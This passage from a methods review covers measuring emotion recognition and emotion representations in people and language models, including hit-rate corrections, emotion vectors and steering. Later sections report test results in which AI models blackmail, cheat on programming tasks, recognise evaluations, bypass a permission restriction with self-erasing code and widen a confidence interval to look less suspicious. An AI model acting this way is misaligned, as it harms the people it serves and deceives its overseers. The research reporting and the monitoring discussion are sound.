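The raw hit rate for surprise is 95%. But the model answered "surprise" 165 times, so the unbiased rate is 95² ÷ (100 × 165), or 55%. This equals the share of surprised faces that the model identified (95%) multiplied by the share of its "surprise" answers that were right (58%). For fear, the raw rate is 30% and the unbiased rate is 30² ÷ (100 × 35), or 26%. The fear rate drops only slightly because the model rarely answered "fear" by mistake.

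The chance level for the unbiased rate is the share of items showing the emotion multiplied by the share of answers naming it. For surprise that is 50% × 82.5%, or 41%, and for fear it is 50% × 17.5%, or 9%. The unbiased rate of 55% for surprise is therefore closer to chance than the 26% for fear. With six equally common emotions and answers spread evenly among them, chance is only 3%, so comparing an unbiased rate with 17%, the chance level for the ordinary hit rate, underrates the respondent.

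Wagner found that almost all papers published from 1979 to 1991 that reported scores for separate emotions used an unsuitable accuracy measure, the wrong chance level or a misapplied statistical test. The standard tests for these scores assume that every answer is independent, which is false when one person judges thirty faces or one model answers the same question a hundred times.

The correction makes a large difference to some of the 1969 results. Of the Fore who answered in their own language, 54% called the fearful faces afraid, but 45% called the surprised faces afraid too. If both kinds of face were equally common, the unbiased rate for fear was at most 0.54² ÷ (0.54 + 0.45), or 29%. Similarly, 50% called the angry faces angry, but 56% called the sad faces angry too, so the limit for anger is 24%. Both limits would be lower if people also used those words for other faces. The unbiased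 rates are probably still above chance, but they are far below the original hit rates.

Bänziger, Mortillaro and Scherer (2011), in *Introducing the Geneva Multimodal Expression Corpus for experimental research on emotion perception*, published raw and unbiased rates side by side. The material was GEMEP, a collection of clips in which actors drew on memory and imagination to portray 17 emotions. These are some of the results for clips with both picture and sound:

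| Emotion | Raw hit rate | Unbiased hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 81% | 70% |
| Disgust | 80% | 52% |
| Surprise | 59% | 20% |
| Anxiety | 58% | 30% |

Surprise and anxiety had the same raw hit rate, but the raters overused "surprise", choosing it 172 times when only 90 of the judgements were of surprised clips. They chose it for 19% of the clips meant to show admiration and 16% of those meant to show interest. Disgust lost points mostly because the raters labelled 31% of the contempt clips as disgust.

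Bänziger and colleagues reported the unbiased rate because other researchers had come to expect it, but they had reservations about it. It assumes that only the intended emotion can be the right answer, which is harsh for realistic performances. For example, raters called 26% of the hot anger clips irritated, which lowers the score as much as calling them joyful would. A single number also doesn't show where the errors came from. Bänziger and colleagues recommend publishing the whole confusion table, which shows how often respondents gave each answer to each kind of item. The table takes up a page, but readers can calculate any score from it, including ones the researcher didn't think of.

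The unbiased rate also depends on the mix of items. If the model above behaved the same way but was given 20 fearful faces instead of 100, it would wrongly answer "surprise" 14 times instead of 70, and its unbiased rate for surprise would rise from 55% to 83%. This score therefore can't be used to compare benchmarks with different proportions of surprise and fear.

### Favourite words in different cultures

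Response bias matters even more when a study compares groups. If one group readily says "surprise" and another readily says "fear", the first will have a higher hit rate for surprise and the second for fear, even if neither is better at telling the faces apart. Something like this could easily happen with the Himba, who applied their word for fear to many sounds besides screams.

In *Cross-Cultural Patterns in Emotion Recognition*, by Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues (2002), American, Indian and Japanese participants each judged faces from all three cultures. This let the researchers separate general differences (one group is better at the task, or its faces are easier to judge) from the effect of the judge and the face coming from the same culture. They corrected the scores for each group's tendency to favour certain answers. They also treated those tendencies as results, because a group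 that often sees anger may habitually explain other people's behaviour differently.

The pattern of mistakes was very similar in the three cultures. This is better evidence of something shared than an above-chance score, because people who were guessing would not make the same mistakes. But it doesn't show what they share, since surprised and fearful faces both have wide eyes, and people everywhere could confuse them without having the same concept of either emotion.

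Researchers who can read a language model's token probabilities can separate a preference for one word from poor discrimination more easily than they could in a person. A model that labels 70 of 100 fearful faces "surprise" may still give "fear" a higher probability for those faces than for surprised ones. To test this, researchers can pair each fearful face with each surprised face and count how often the fearful one gets the higher probability of "fear". A result of 50% means the model can't tell the two expressions apart, while 95% means it can and its errors come from a preference for "surprise". The paper still needs the confusion table, because users see only the word the model outputs.

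### Agreement with the average person

Many studies of models use ratings instead of labels, and they usually score a model by the correlation between its ratings and the average human ratings. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, used four public collections of words and pictures that large groups of people had already rated. They gave the same rating tasks to GPT-4o and four smaller models, running each model twenty times and counting each run as a participant.

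GPT-4o's ratings were very close to the human averages. For words, the correlations were between 0.89 and 0.93 for the five emotion scales (happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust), 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. Ogg and colleagues conclude that the models fit a five-emotion framework better than one built on valence and arousal. But the correlation for valence was as high as those for the emotions, so the difference comes almost entirely from arousal, the weakest scale overall. *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (Suominen, 2026) makes a similar, more recent claim. It compared GPT-4's ratings with self-reports from 519 people on 48 emotions and related scales.

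These correlations are impressive, and for some purposes they are enough. A researcher who needs fifty upsetting pictures for an experiment can probably let a model pick them. However, a correlation with an average leaves out a lot of information.

A high correlation with average human ratings doesn't show that a model resembles a person. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so an average is much easier to predict than any one person's ratings. If two people's ratings typically correlate at 0.4, one person's ratings will correlate with the average of a very large group at only about 0.63 (the square root of 0.4). A model whose ratings correlate with that average at 0.9 therefore matches it more closely than nearly anyone in the group does, so its ratings are unlike a typical person's.

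The average may also be an answer that hardly anyone gave. If half the raters find a picture of a boxing match thrilling and give it 5 for happiness, and half find it horrible and give it 1, the average is 3. A model that answers 3 gets the top score, even though no rater chose 3. Such disagreement can be systematic. In six experiments with 671 people, *Profound individual differences in contextualized emotion perception* (2025) found that some people rely mainly on the face and others mainly on the surrounding scene, and that these differences were stable over time and across tasks and pictures. A person of each kind can look at the same picture of a man scowling at a party and consistently see different emotions.

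The normative ratings that come with a picture set (the averages that researchers use to choose their material) describe how one group of people answered at one time, not a fixed property of the pictures. Researchers who use them as an answer key for a model should at least report how much the original raters disagreed about each item. Older public sets may also have been in the model's training data.

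Ogg and colleagues measured disagreement and found that the twenty runs of each model varied less than the human raters did in every comparison, even though they prompted each model to use the full range of the scale. The result is hard to interpret, because twenty runs of one model differ only in the random choice of tokens. The researcher controls this randomness with a setting called temperature, and at zero the runs would hardly differ. Twenty runs are closer to one person answering twenty times than to twenty people. A better comparison would look at how a model's answers vary from one situation to another.

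### The same layout with sharper borders

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), a study from Pennsylvania State University, made that comparison with 72 Americans and eight models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It used 270 short scenarios, about 18 for each of 15 emotions, and each person rated 30 of them. For each scenario, people and models answered 17 questions about how they would see the situation, such as how pleasant it was or how much effort it took. Psychologists call these judgements appraisals. The questions came from a 1985 study by Smith and Ellsworth and used a scale from 1 to 11.

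Each prompt began "Imagine that you recently" and ended by naming the emotion "you felt", so respondents didn't have to work it out. The study is therefore about how people and models think of emotions such as guilt, not whether they recognise them.

Each scenario gives 17 numbers, which the researchers treated as a point in a space with 17 dimensions, so each emotion becomes a cloud of about 18 points. They compared clouds using the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. The calculation pairs the points of the two clouds so that the average squared distance between paired points is as small as possible, then takes the square root of that average. For example, on a single scale, if the guilt scenarios score 2 and 4 and the pride scenarios score 7 and 9, each point has to move 5 steps, so the distance is 5.

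They calculated two distances for every model and for the human data. The between-emotion distance is the average distance over all pairs of emotions. For the within-emotion distance, they split each emotion's scenarios into two random halves, measured the distance between the halves, and averaged over 30 splits. Dividing the first distance by the second gives a separation ratio, which is high when emotions are far apart and each one is compact.

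People had a lower separation ratio than all eight models. The models placed different emotions further apart and varied less within each one, and both differences were significant for every model. The newest models were the most extreme. Further tests pointed the same way:

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Working out which of the 15 emotions a set of ratings belongs to (F1) | 0.26 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
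| Telling two emotions apart from the ratings (guessing gives 0.50) | 0.76 | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Number of questions that effectively separate a pair of emotions | 9.1 | 2.8 to 4.0 |

Yet the broad layout of the emotions was similar in people and models, which is why this study and Ogg's can both be right. For example, people's average pleasantness ratings might be 2, 3 and 4 for three guilt scenarios and 7, 8 and 9 for three relief scenarios, while a model answers 1, 1 and 2 for guilt and 10, 10 and 11 for relief. The correlation is 0.97, even though the model puts the two emotions 9 points apart on average instead of 5 and its answers within each emotion cover half the range. A person who feels guilty in an unusual way might notice the narrower range if the model's advice assumes that all guilt is alike.

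The models also resembled one another. For each of the 15 emotions, clouds from different models were closer together than clouds from random groups of people. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. The researchers suggest that shared pretraining text may be the reason, as it may be for Jeong's twelve.

Naming the emotion could have caused the whole effect, since a model may give a textbook answer when the prompt says "guilt". So the researchers removed the name and tested the models again. The separation shrank somewhat, but every model was still more categorical than the people, even though the people had seen the name. The researchers had edited each scenario until it clearly suggested its emotion, but without the name, the models took it for a different emotion 47% of the time on average. The difference from people remained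 when the researchers analyzed only the scenarios that the models had interpreted as intended.

The human data are weaker. If all 72 participants had rated 30 scenarios each, every scenario could have had eight ratings, but some participants skipped scenarios and the researchers removed poor-quality responses, which left an average of 3.7. These ratings agreed only modestly, and their average had a reliability of 0.44, which implies a reliability of about 0.18 for a single rater. This noise makes emotions harder to tell apart, so it would lower the human F1 even if every participant had perfectly distinct emotion concepts. The researchers report that their results hold when they control for sampling noise.

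Each participant rated only about two scenarios per emotion, so the human ratings for guilt combine the views of many people, while each model's ratings come from one model. If one person blames themselves heavily for a mistake and another hardly at all, their average lands in the middle of the scale, and averages in the middle make emotions look closer together than they are for either person. The most direct check would be to have a few people rate all 270 scenarios. Each would answer 4,590 questions, which is tedious but possible over several weeks. Models probably do vary less than humans within an emotion, since the finding is so consistent, but nobody yet knows how much of the gap would remain if models were compared with a single person.

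### What to report

Suppose 100 readers of the message about the absent brother choose among four words, and 45 choose "lonely", 30 "sad", 15 "hopeful" and 10 "guilty". A model outputs "lonely" every time. Whether it has performed well depends on how the answers are scored.

| Score | Always says "lonely" | Matches the readers' spread |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer is the readers' most common one | Yes | Yes |
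| Agreement with a randomly chosen reader | 45% | 33% |
| Agreement between two readers, for comparison | 33% | 33% |
| Share of answers that would have to change to match the readers' spread | 55% | 0% |

The second row is the most likely to mislead. The model agrees with readers more often than they agree with each other, so it could be reported as better than human. But it got that score by always giving the most popular answer, which anyone could do after seeing the results. Something similar may partly explain Hallmen's finding that models agreed with an expert better than a second expert did. The figure for agreement between people is still essential, because without it nobody can tell whether 45% is poor or about as good as the item allows, but a model that reaches it may still have room to improve.

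How much a model's answers should vary depends on what it is used for. A company sorting complaints by emotion needs the most common answer, given consistently. Using a model in place of survey participants requires the full range of answers, as does building a chatbot that has to consider more than one reading of an upsetting message. Asking a model to play different people does not reliably produce that range. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, giving the models different nationalities left the structure of their answers almost unchanged. Giving them different personalities reduced the separation between emotions relative to the spread within them, but the personalities that reduced it most also moved the ratings further from people's answers.

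Studies that use labels should report, as their basic result, a confusion table for each model and each group of people, with equal numbers of items per emotion where possible. They can also report unbiased hit rates, with the chance levels for those rates. Studies that use ratings should report the model's correlation with the human average next to the correlation between a typical person's ratings and the average of the other people's. They should also report the spread of ratings within each emotion and, separately, the spread across repeated runs of the same item, along with the temperature used.

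All of this requires the individual human answers. Researchers can keep these with almost no extra effort, but many datasets include only averages or majority labels, and later analysis cannot recover the individual answers from them.

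## Reading emotion from a model's internal activity

A language model's answers depend on the format, the prompt and the scoring rule. Researchers who can record a model's activations may be able to study its emotion concepts without asking it questions. But they still have to decide which emotions to look for, and they usually start from a list of emotion words.

### How the emotion vectors are made

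Most later work on this subject refers to Anthropic's emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Hollowell found that only one of eight recent papers followed the same procedure. It starts with the 205,200 stories described earlier, 1,200 for each of 171 emotion words. The model reads every story while software records its activations at each layer. The researchers average these over the story, starting at the 50th token because the emotion may not be clear before then. They average again over all the stories for one emotion, then subtract the average for all the emotions:

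vector for emotion e = mₑ − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₇₁) / 171

Here mₑ is the average for emotion e. The subtraction removes what the stories share, such as English grammar and Claude's way of writing fiction.

Anthropic found that these vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. So the team ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and found the directions in which those activations varied most, taking just enough of them to account for half the variation. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along those directions:

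cleaned vector = v − UUᵀv

The columns of U are the neutral directions, and UUᵀv is the part of v that lies along them.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for afraid, (1, 2) for calm and (3, 5) for sad. Subtracting the overall average, (3, 3), gives the vectors (2, −1), (−2, −1) and (0, 2). If neutral dialogues vary only in the second number, cleaning sets that number to zero in each vector. The afraid and calm vectors become exact opposites, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the sad vector becomes (0, 0). Real activations have thousands of numbers, so cleaning is unlikely to erase a whole vector, but it can remove emotional information along with the noise.

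To measure how active a vector is at some token, researchers compare its direction with that of the activations h, often by cosine similarity:

activity = (h · v) / (length of h × length of v)

The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Anthropic mostly used a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

### Valence, arousal and a replication

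Anthropic used principal component analysis to see how the 171 vectors are arranged. The method finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first direction ran from panic to optimism and accounted for 26% of the variation. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones. A 1977 study by Albert Mehrabian and James Russell, who later became the leading critic of the face studies, provided human ratings of valence and arousal for 45 of the words. The first direction had the correlation of 0.81 with the valence ratings mentioned earlier, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with the arousal ratings.

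Hollowell's replication used a version of Gemma 2 that had not yet been trained as an assistant. The correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. With only 45 words, the difference between 0.72 and 0.81 could easily be due to chance.

Hollowell nevertheless did not count arousal as replicated, because the study required each result to hold for word lists of different sizes and at different depths in the model. Valence met this requirement. For arousal, the median correlation fell to 0.43 with random sets of 27 words, and the correlation switched between positive and negative in the earlier layers. The rule is strict but sensible, since a basic feature of the model should not depend on how many words the researcher chose. A combination of several directions, fitted to the human ratings, reached a correlation of 0.89, so Gemma does contain information about arousal. But arousal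 was the second main direction only with a long word list and in the later layers.

Another of Hollowell's tests shows that the valence result needs little computation. Before its first layer, a model looks up an embedding for each token, a set of numbers that doesn't depend on context. Hollowell built emotion vectors from the average embeddings of the tokens in the same stories. These vectors had a correlation of 0.48 with human valence ratings, but only 0.18 with arousal ratings. The "afraid" and "scared" vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.99 at the layer used for the main analysis. So a good part of the valence pattern comes from which words the stories contain, and a high correlation with human ratings is weak evidence for anything more.

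### The forced-choice objection

*The Concept Is Not the State* says that Anthropic rediscovered its own word list, and describes this as another case of the forced-choice problem. It suggests that the vectors' groupings, such as fear with anxiety, may come from the list rather than the model.

Part of this objection is certainly right. The method produces a vector for any label, as long as there are stories written for it. If researchers had Claude write 1,200 stories about characters who feel "pax", the made-up word from Russell's experiments, they would get a "pax" vector. If the model has a state that the list has no word for, the analysis can show it only as a mixture of the listed emotions.

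The choice of words for the list also affects each word's vector, because the vector is measured from the average for the whole list. Suppose activations were a single number, averaging 9 for happy stories and 3 each for sad and fearful ones. The overall average would be 5, and the vectors +4, −2 and −2. If the researcher added "content", also at 9, the overall average would rise to 6 and the original three vectors would become +3, −3 and −3, though the model had not changed. In real data from Gemma, Hollowell found that 93 of the 171 emotions fell on the unpleasant side of the model's main direction, and a comparison with independent ratings showed that this tilt came from the choice of words.

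However, the comparison with forced choice is inexact because the method has something like a "none of these" option. Each emotion vector gives its own reading, and all 171 can be close to zero. Anthropic also has evidence against several parts of the objection.

| Part of the objection | Evidence against it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The vectors fit only the stories used to make them | They are active on suitable passages in ordinary documents | Their highest readings often fall on irrelevant tokens |
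| They detect only emotional wording | They respond to a drug dose and to the word "not" | A larger dose changes the danger as well as the likely fear |
| They have no effect on behaviour | Steering changes behaviour | The label may not describe what the direction does |
| The researchers chose the categories | None | Which categories an analysis without the list would find |

### What makes the vectors respond

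Anthropic's vectors respond to passages in ordinary documents that fit their emotions. Hollowell found the same with Gemma and 47,274 documents, and also looked at which token gave each vector its highest reading. For 90 of the 171 vectors (53%), that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens more often, 66% of the time, so the emotion vectors were not just picking up noise. But eight of the ten vectors for joyful emotions peaked on the same token, a digit in a label that had replaced somebody's name in a chat log.

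The fear vectors overlapped too. Hollowell took the 20 highest-scoring passages for each of 16 fear words and found only 72 different peaks out of a possible 320. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. Hollowell compares the whole group to a single detector for racing hearts. A list of 171 words therefore doesn't produce 171 separate detectors, and a reading averaged over a passage is more trustworthy than a reading at one token.

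Hollowell also reports that vectors pointing in similar directions tend to be active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two kinds of similarity. Much of this correlation follows from the mathematics, so it is weaker confirmation from natural text than it seems. Two almost identical vectors will give almost identical readings on any text, including text that has nothing to do with emotion.

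A check closer to free response looks at which words a vector makes the model more likely to produce. Researchers multiply the vector by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Anthropic's "sad" vector most raised the scores of words such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the "desperate" vector raised those of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". This is good evidence that the labels fit, because the stories used to make the "desperate" vector were not allowed to contain that word.

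*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026) repeated this test with Llama 3.1 8B. For 57 of the 171 emotions, the emotion's own word was among the 20 tokens that its vector favoured most.

The drug-dose test described earlier showed that the vectors don't depend on emotional wording. In another version, the user feels "really great" after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and wants help getting more. The early layers show no clear difference, but in later layers the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger dose. The user's stated mood is cheerful in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Anthropic interprets the vector's activity as the model's assessment of the situation. Hong tested four emotion vectors on each of six similar templates, and 19 of the 24 readings moved in the expected direction as the number changed.

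Negation gives a similar result. In the early layers, an emotion's vector is active whether the user says they feel the emotion or says they don't. By the later layers, its activity for the negated sentence has dropped almost to zero, whereas a simple word detector would respond the same way to both sentences.

### What steering adds

The size of the push in a steering experiment depends on a chosen strength, s:

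new activations = h + s × N × v / (length of v)

N is the typical length of the activations at that layer, so s = 0.05 adds a push 5% as long as the activations usually are. A negative value of s pushes the other way. Anthropic used this strength in the blackmail scenario, and pushed both ways along each vector:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
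| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Pushing in the opposite direction reverses the effect, so it is unlikely that the push only disrupts the model. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in this scenario because it recognised the test too often, so these rates apply only to the earlier version.

Steering with other vectors provided a partial discriminant test. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone can't explain the results. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but with strong steering the rate fell again, because the assistant exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts. These differences would be hard to explain if the vectors carried only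 valence and arousal.

The effect on cheating in the seven programming tasks was also large. As the strength of "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to 70%. The same change in "calm" lowered it from about 65% to 10%.

It is less clear that such effects occur in other models. In the activity-preference experiment with Claude, vectors that were active on activities it liked also made it like activities more when researchers added them. The correlation between the two effects across 35 vectors was 0.85, but Hong found a correlation of −0.96 in Llama. Only three of the 35 vectors moved Llama's preferences in the expected direction, and the shifts were tiny. The "content" vector lowered Llama's ratings by 4.6 points on average, whereas "blissful" raised Claude's by 212.

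Hong counted this correlation as a success because the criterion ignored its sign. That is too generous, since a correlation in the opposite direction doesn't support the prediction. Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, which may have made pleasant vectors strengthen the model's rejection of harmful activities. But in a smaller trial with the same model and 30 emotion words, all ten vectors tested had moved preferences in the expected direction. Safety training therefore can't be the whole explanation, and something in the procedure probably matters too.

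### Technical choices that change the vectors

Jeong found similar emotion vectors in different models using the same procedure on all of them. Jeong also varied the procedure for two of the models and correlated the resulting rankings of emotion pairs.

| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model read passages or wrote its own | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight settings within the writing method | 0.02 | 0.03 |
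| Precision of the model's numbers (16 or 8 bits) | 0.22 | 0.53 |

For comparison, the average correlation between different models under one procedure was 0.83. The eight settings included the layer, the token at which to record activations, the number of samples and what to subtract from the average. Two papers could both report taking emotion vectors from text the model had written and otherwise have almost nothing in common.

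The figures of 0.02 and 0.03 probably exaggerate the problem. One group of settings used a single prompt and a single sample per emotion, and a vector from one sample mostly reflects what that sample happened to contain. The other group used five prompts and ten samples from each, but the model always chose its most likely next token, so the ten samples from each prompt would normally be identical. Too little text could therefore account for much of the disagreement. Jeong changed all eight settings together, so it's unclear from the results which of them mattered.

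Researchers can check how noisy their emotion vectors are by splitting their stories into two halves, making a set of vectors from each and correlating the two sets. If the correlation is only 0.1, the vectors are too noisy to compare with those from other studies. If the correlation is 0.95 and changing the layer reduces it to 0.1, the layer matters. Anthropic's vectors should do well on the split-half check because each comes from 1,200 stories.

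### Emotion or only sentiment

Sentiment means whether a text is positive or negative. If a "joy" vector captures little besides sentiment, calling it joy overstates the evidence. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, using two small Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They made vectors for four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions from labelled online comments instead of generated stories.

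Readings on the eight vectors were enough to classify tweets as positive or negative with 89% accuracy in the smaller model and 91% in the larger one. Khan and colleagues also averaged the activations for positive texts and for negative texts and took the difference as a sentiment direction. They then measured how much of this direction, d, lay within the space that the emotion vectors span:

coverage = (length of the part of d inside the emotion space)² / (length of d)²

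Coverage was between 41% and 67%, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces of the same size. This is unsurprising for a set of pleasant and unpleasant emotions, but a researcher who steers with "joy" should also steer with general positivity, and claim an effect of joy only if the results differ.

The study also shows how much the cleaning step can matter. Khan and colleagues subtracted the average of the unpleasant vectors from the average of the pleasant ones and steered the models with the difference. After cleaning, this vector changed the models' sentiment judgements more than any of 50 random directions of the same length. Without cleaning, at least one random direction always had a larger effect. At the layers used, a single direction accounted for more than 99% of the variation in neutral text and had obscured most of the emotional information.

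Khan and colleagues then deleted the emotion space from the activations. This reduced accuracy on tweets by more than 9 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for a random space. But the emotion space held a larger part of the activations, so deleting it was a bigger change. When they made the two changes equal in size, deleting the emotion space reduced accuracy by only 2.4 points more than the random deletion in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger one. For film reviews, the difference was about 0.6 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish "a uniquely emotional mechanism".

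Models this small may organise emotion differently from Claude. But the lesson about the size of a change to the activations applies to any model, because a larger change will usually have a larger effect, whatever its direction represents.

### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors may track features of a situation, such as how many options are left, how likely someone is to be watching, and whether an action can be undone. Writers often describe characters who run out of options as desperate. A model could therefore represent "few options left", and researchers with a list of emotion words would find that representation and call it desperation.

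Peiris draws on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. The card reports that pleasant emotion vectors made the model more likely to take destructive actions and unpleasant ones made it less likely. Personality trait vectors also had an effect, and the one for "perfectionist", which is not an emotion, worked in the same direction as the one for "paranoia". Peiris thinks both put the model into a careful, risk-aware context.

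In another episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose during the failed attempts and dropped when the model adopted a trivial approach. Activity along the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that satisfaction makes no sense here because the model had achieved nothing. But the model had gone from being stuck to presenting finished work.

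The personality vectors are the better evidence, because they show that something other than an emotion can have the same effect. The wrong proof is much weaker evidence, since people are often satisfied with wrong proofs they think are right. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating in Anthropic's experiments, the steered model should have sounded desperate, but people can act out of desperation and still write a composed email.

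The two explanations also overlap. Ekman included common kinds of triggering event among the characteristics of a basic emotion, and other psychologists describe emotions by how a person judges the situation, as in the appraisal questions mentioned earlier. A representation meaning "I am running out of options, and it matters" contains much of what these psychologists would call desperation. The explanations make different predictions mainly when a situation occurs without its usual emotion.

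Peiris proposes using both main tools, emotion vectors and a method that finds features without emotion labels, on the same episodes. The system card reports emotion vectors but not these features for the failed tasks, and the features but not emotion vectors for episodes in which the model concealed what it was doing. In one of the concealment episodes, the model got around a permission restriction with code that erased itself. In another, it widened a confidence interval to make its answer look less suspicious.

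If the emotion vectors stay flat during concealment while features for concealment are strongly active, a safety monitor that tracks only emotion vectors would miss the concealment. For the failed tasks, Peiris would check whether features related to cheating become active before the "desperate" vector or at the same time. If so, Peiris would treat desperation as a by-product of the situation. Anthropic has the tools to measure both vectors and features, and Peiris notes that it may already have the results for the concealment episodes. Any system card that reports emotion vectors for misbehaviour should include this comparison between vectors and features.

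If emotion vectors stay flat during concealment, they don't cover everything that matters for safety, but "desperate" could still be the right name for a vector that is active in other episodes. The order in which two signals appear also doesn't settle which one causes the cheating. A more direct test would use stories in which emotion and situation vary separately.

| | Calm character | Desperate character |
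|---|---|---|
| Few options left | A climber trapped by a storm settles down to wait | A climber trapped by a storm tries everything at once |
| Many options left | An applicant with five job offers thinks them over | An applicant with five job offers can't bear to choose |

Comparing the rows would give a vector for having few options, and comparing the columns would give one for desperation. Researchers could then steer the model with each vector at the same strength in the blackmail scenario. If the few-options vector raised blackmail from 22% to 70% and the desperation vector only to 25%, the result would strongly favor Peiris's explanation. The opposite result would support Anthropic's. If both vectors had large effects, the model would be using both kinds of information.

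### Analyses that do not start from emotion words

The unlabelled features in the system card come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding together a few features from a very large set. The features have no assigned meanings during training. Researchers name each one afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active, much as a coder reads free-response answers before grouping them. If they find a feature for being trapped but none for desperation, that is a kind of evidence against the emotion label that the 171 words could not provide.

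The researcher's expectations can still affect the names. Someone looking for emotions may call a feature "panic" when "deadline" would fit just as well. To guard against this, one person could name the feature from half of its top passages, and another could use the name to pick out the other half from a mixed set. Researchers also have to choose which of many thousands of features to report. Wu and colleagues, whom Anthropic cites, found emotion features with sparse autoencoders, and these were also arranged by valence and arousal. This suggests that the arrangement doesn't depend on Anthropic's word list, although someone still had to decide which features counted as emotional.

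Peiris reports that the ten emotion vectors closest to a feature for unsafe and risky code were all for unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.13. Two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so the connection is probably real. But the square of 0.13 is 0.017, so any one of those vectors accounts for less than 2% of the feature. Peiris suggests making the same calculation for the concealment features, which would need no new experiments.

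Activation verbalisers come closer to free response because they describe activations in ordinary language. In the episode with the self-erasing code, the description was "escalating excitement" while the model built the workaround and "cleanup to avoid detection" while it hid the evidence. The first phrase names an emotion and the second a strategy, and neither was chosen from a list. However, the verbaliser also produces language, so it may add an emotion because one would suit the story. The fieldworkers in New Guinea had a similar problem with translators. Researchers could test a verbaliser by giving a reader its description of one passage and asking which of several passages it came from. The wrong choices should describe the same events with a different emotion, or the reader could identify the passage from the plot alone.

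These methods address the choice of categories. For steering, the more urgent need is better controls.

| Control or method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | The effect is not just disruption | Most random directions mean nothing to the model |
| General positive or negative vector | The effect needs more than sentiment | Says nothing about situations |
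| Vectors for personality traits or situations | The effect is specific to emotion | The researcher has to think of the right rivals |
| Features found without labels | Which categories appear without a word list | Someone has to name and select them |
| Text descriptions of activations | Content that nobody thought to look for | The description may include plausible additions |

Random vectors are the easiest control, and every steering study should include them, but beating them is a low standard, like beating chance in a matching task. Khan and colleagues found that their sentiment direction always had a stronger effect than their emotion-based one, which they could not have learned from random vectors. In the blackmail scenario, the obvious alternatives to "desperate" are urgency, determination and having few options. If an "urgent" vector raises the blackmail rate just as much, a company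 can still use the "desperate" vector as a warning signal, but it shouldn't claim that the model blackmails people because it is desperate.

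## A complete study design, worked through

Safeguards that work well separately can interfere with one another. A neutral question, for example, is much less useful if a list of emotion words follows it. The two hypothetical studies below combine the safeguards. One tests whether a model recognises emotion, and the other tests whether it has an emotion-like state. Their results are invented for illustration.

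### Published guidance

Researchers can start from recent general advice on testing language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About half came with evidence that they measured what they were meant to, and only 16% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review advises developers to define what they want to measure, stop other skills (such as following a strict output format) from affecting the score, sample items representatively, prepare for contamination and analyse errors. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft voluntary guide to such tests.

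This guidance covers benchmarks of every kind, so it is too general to show which rival explanations matter most for emotion. The history of the face studies is more useful for that.

### Study one: does the model recognise emotion?

The claim is that the model identifies writers' emotions roughly as well as a human reader does. The researchers preregister the study by publishing the claim, the analysis and the result that would refute the claim before they collect any data. The claim fails if the model scores more than 10 percentage points below a single human reader when both use their own words to answer a neutral question about natural messages.

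Each of 528 volunteers supplies one message they really sent, without any sentence that states the emotion, and one they write on request to show a named emotion. For both, they describe the feeling in a few words of their own. Because the same people write both kinds of message, differences between writers can't explain a difference in scores between the two kinds.

Respondents answer in one of three formats: the usual six emotion words, the same list plus "none of these", or their own words. Half the questions read "Which emotion is the writer feeling?" and the other half read "How are things for the writer?" Three formats, two sources and two question wordings make 12 combinations, or cells.

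Two of the safeguards need extra care when combined. The neutral question is neutral only in the free-response cells. "None of these" can be the right answer only if some of the writers felt nothing in particular, so the volunteers should supply a few messages written in that state.

### How many messages

Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall from 70% to 60% correct between two formats. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the study's power) of detecting a real one. The number of messages needed for each format is

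(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 353

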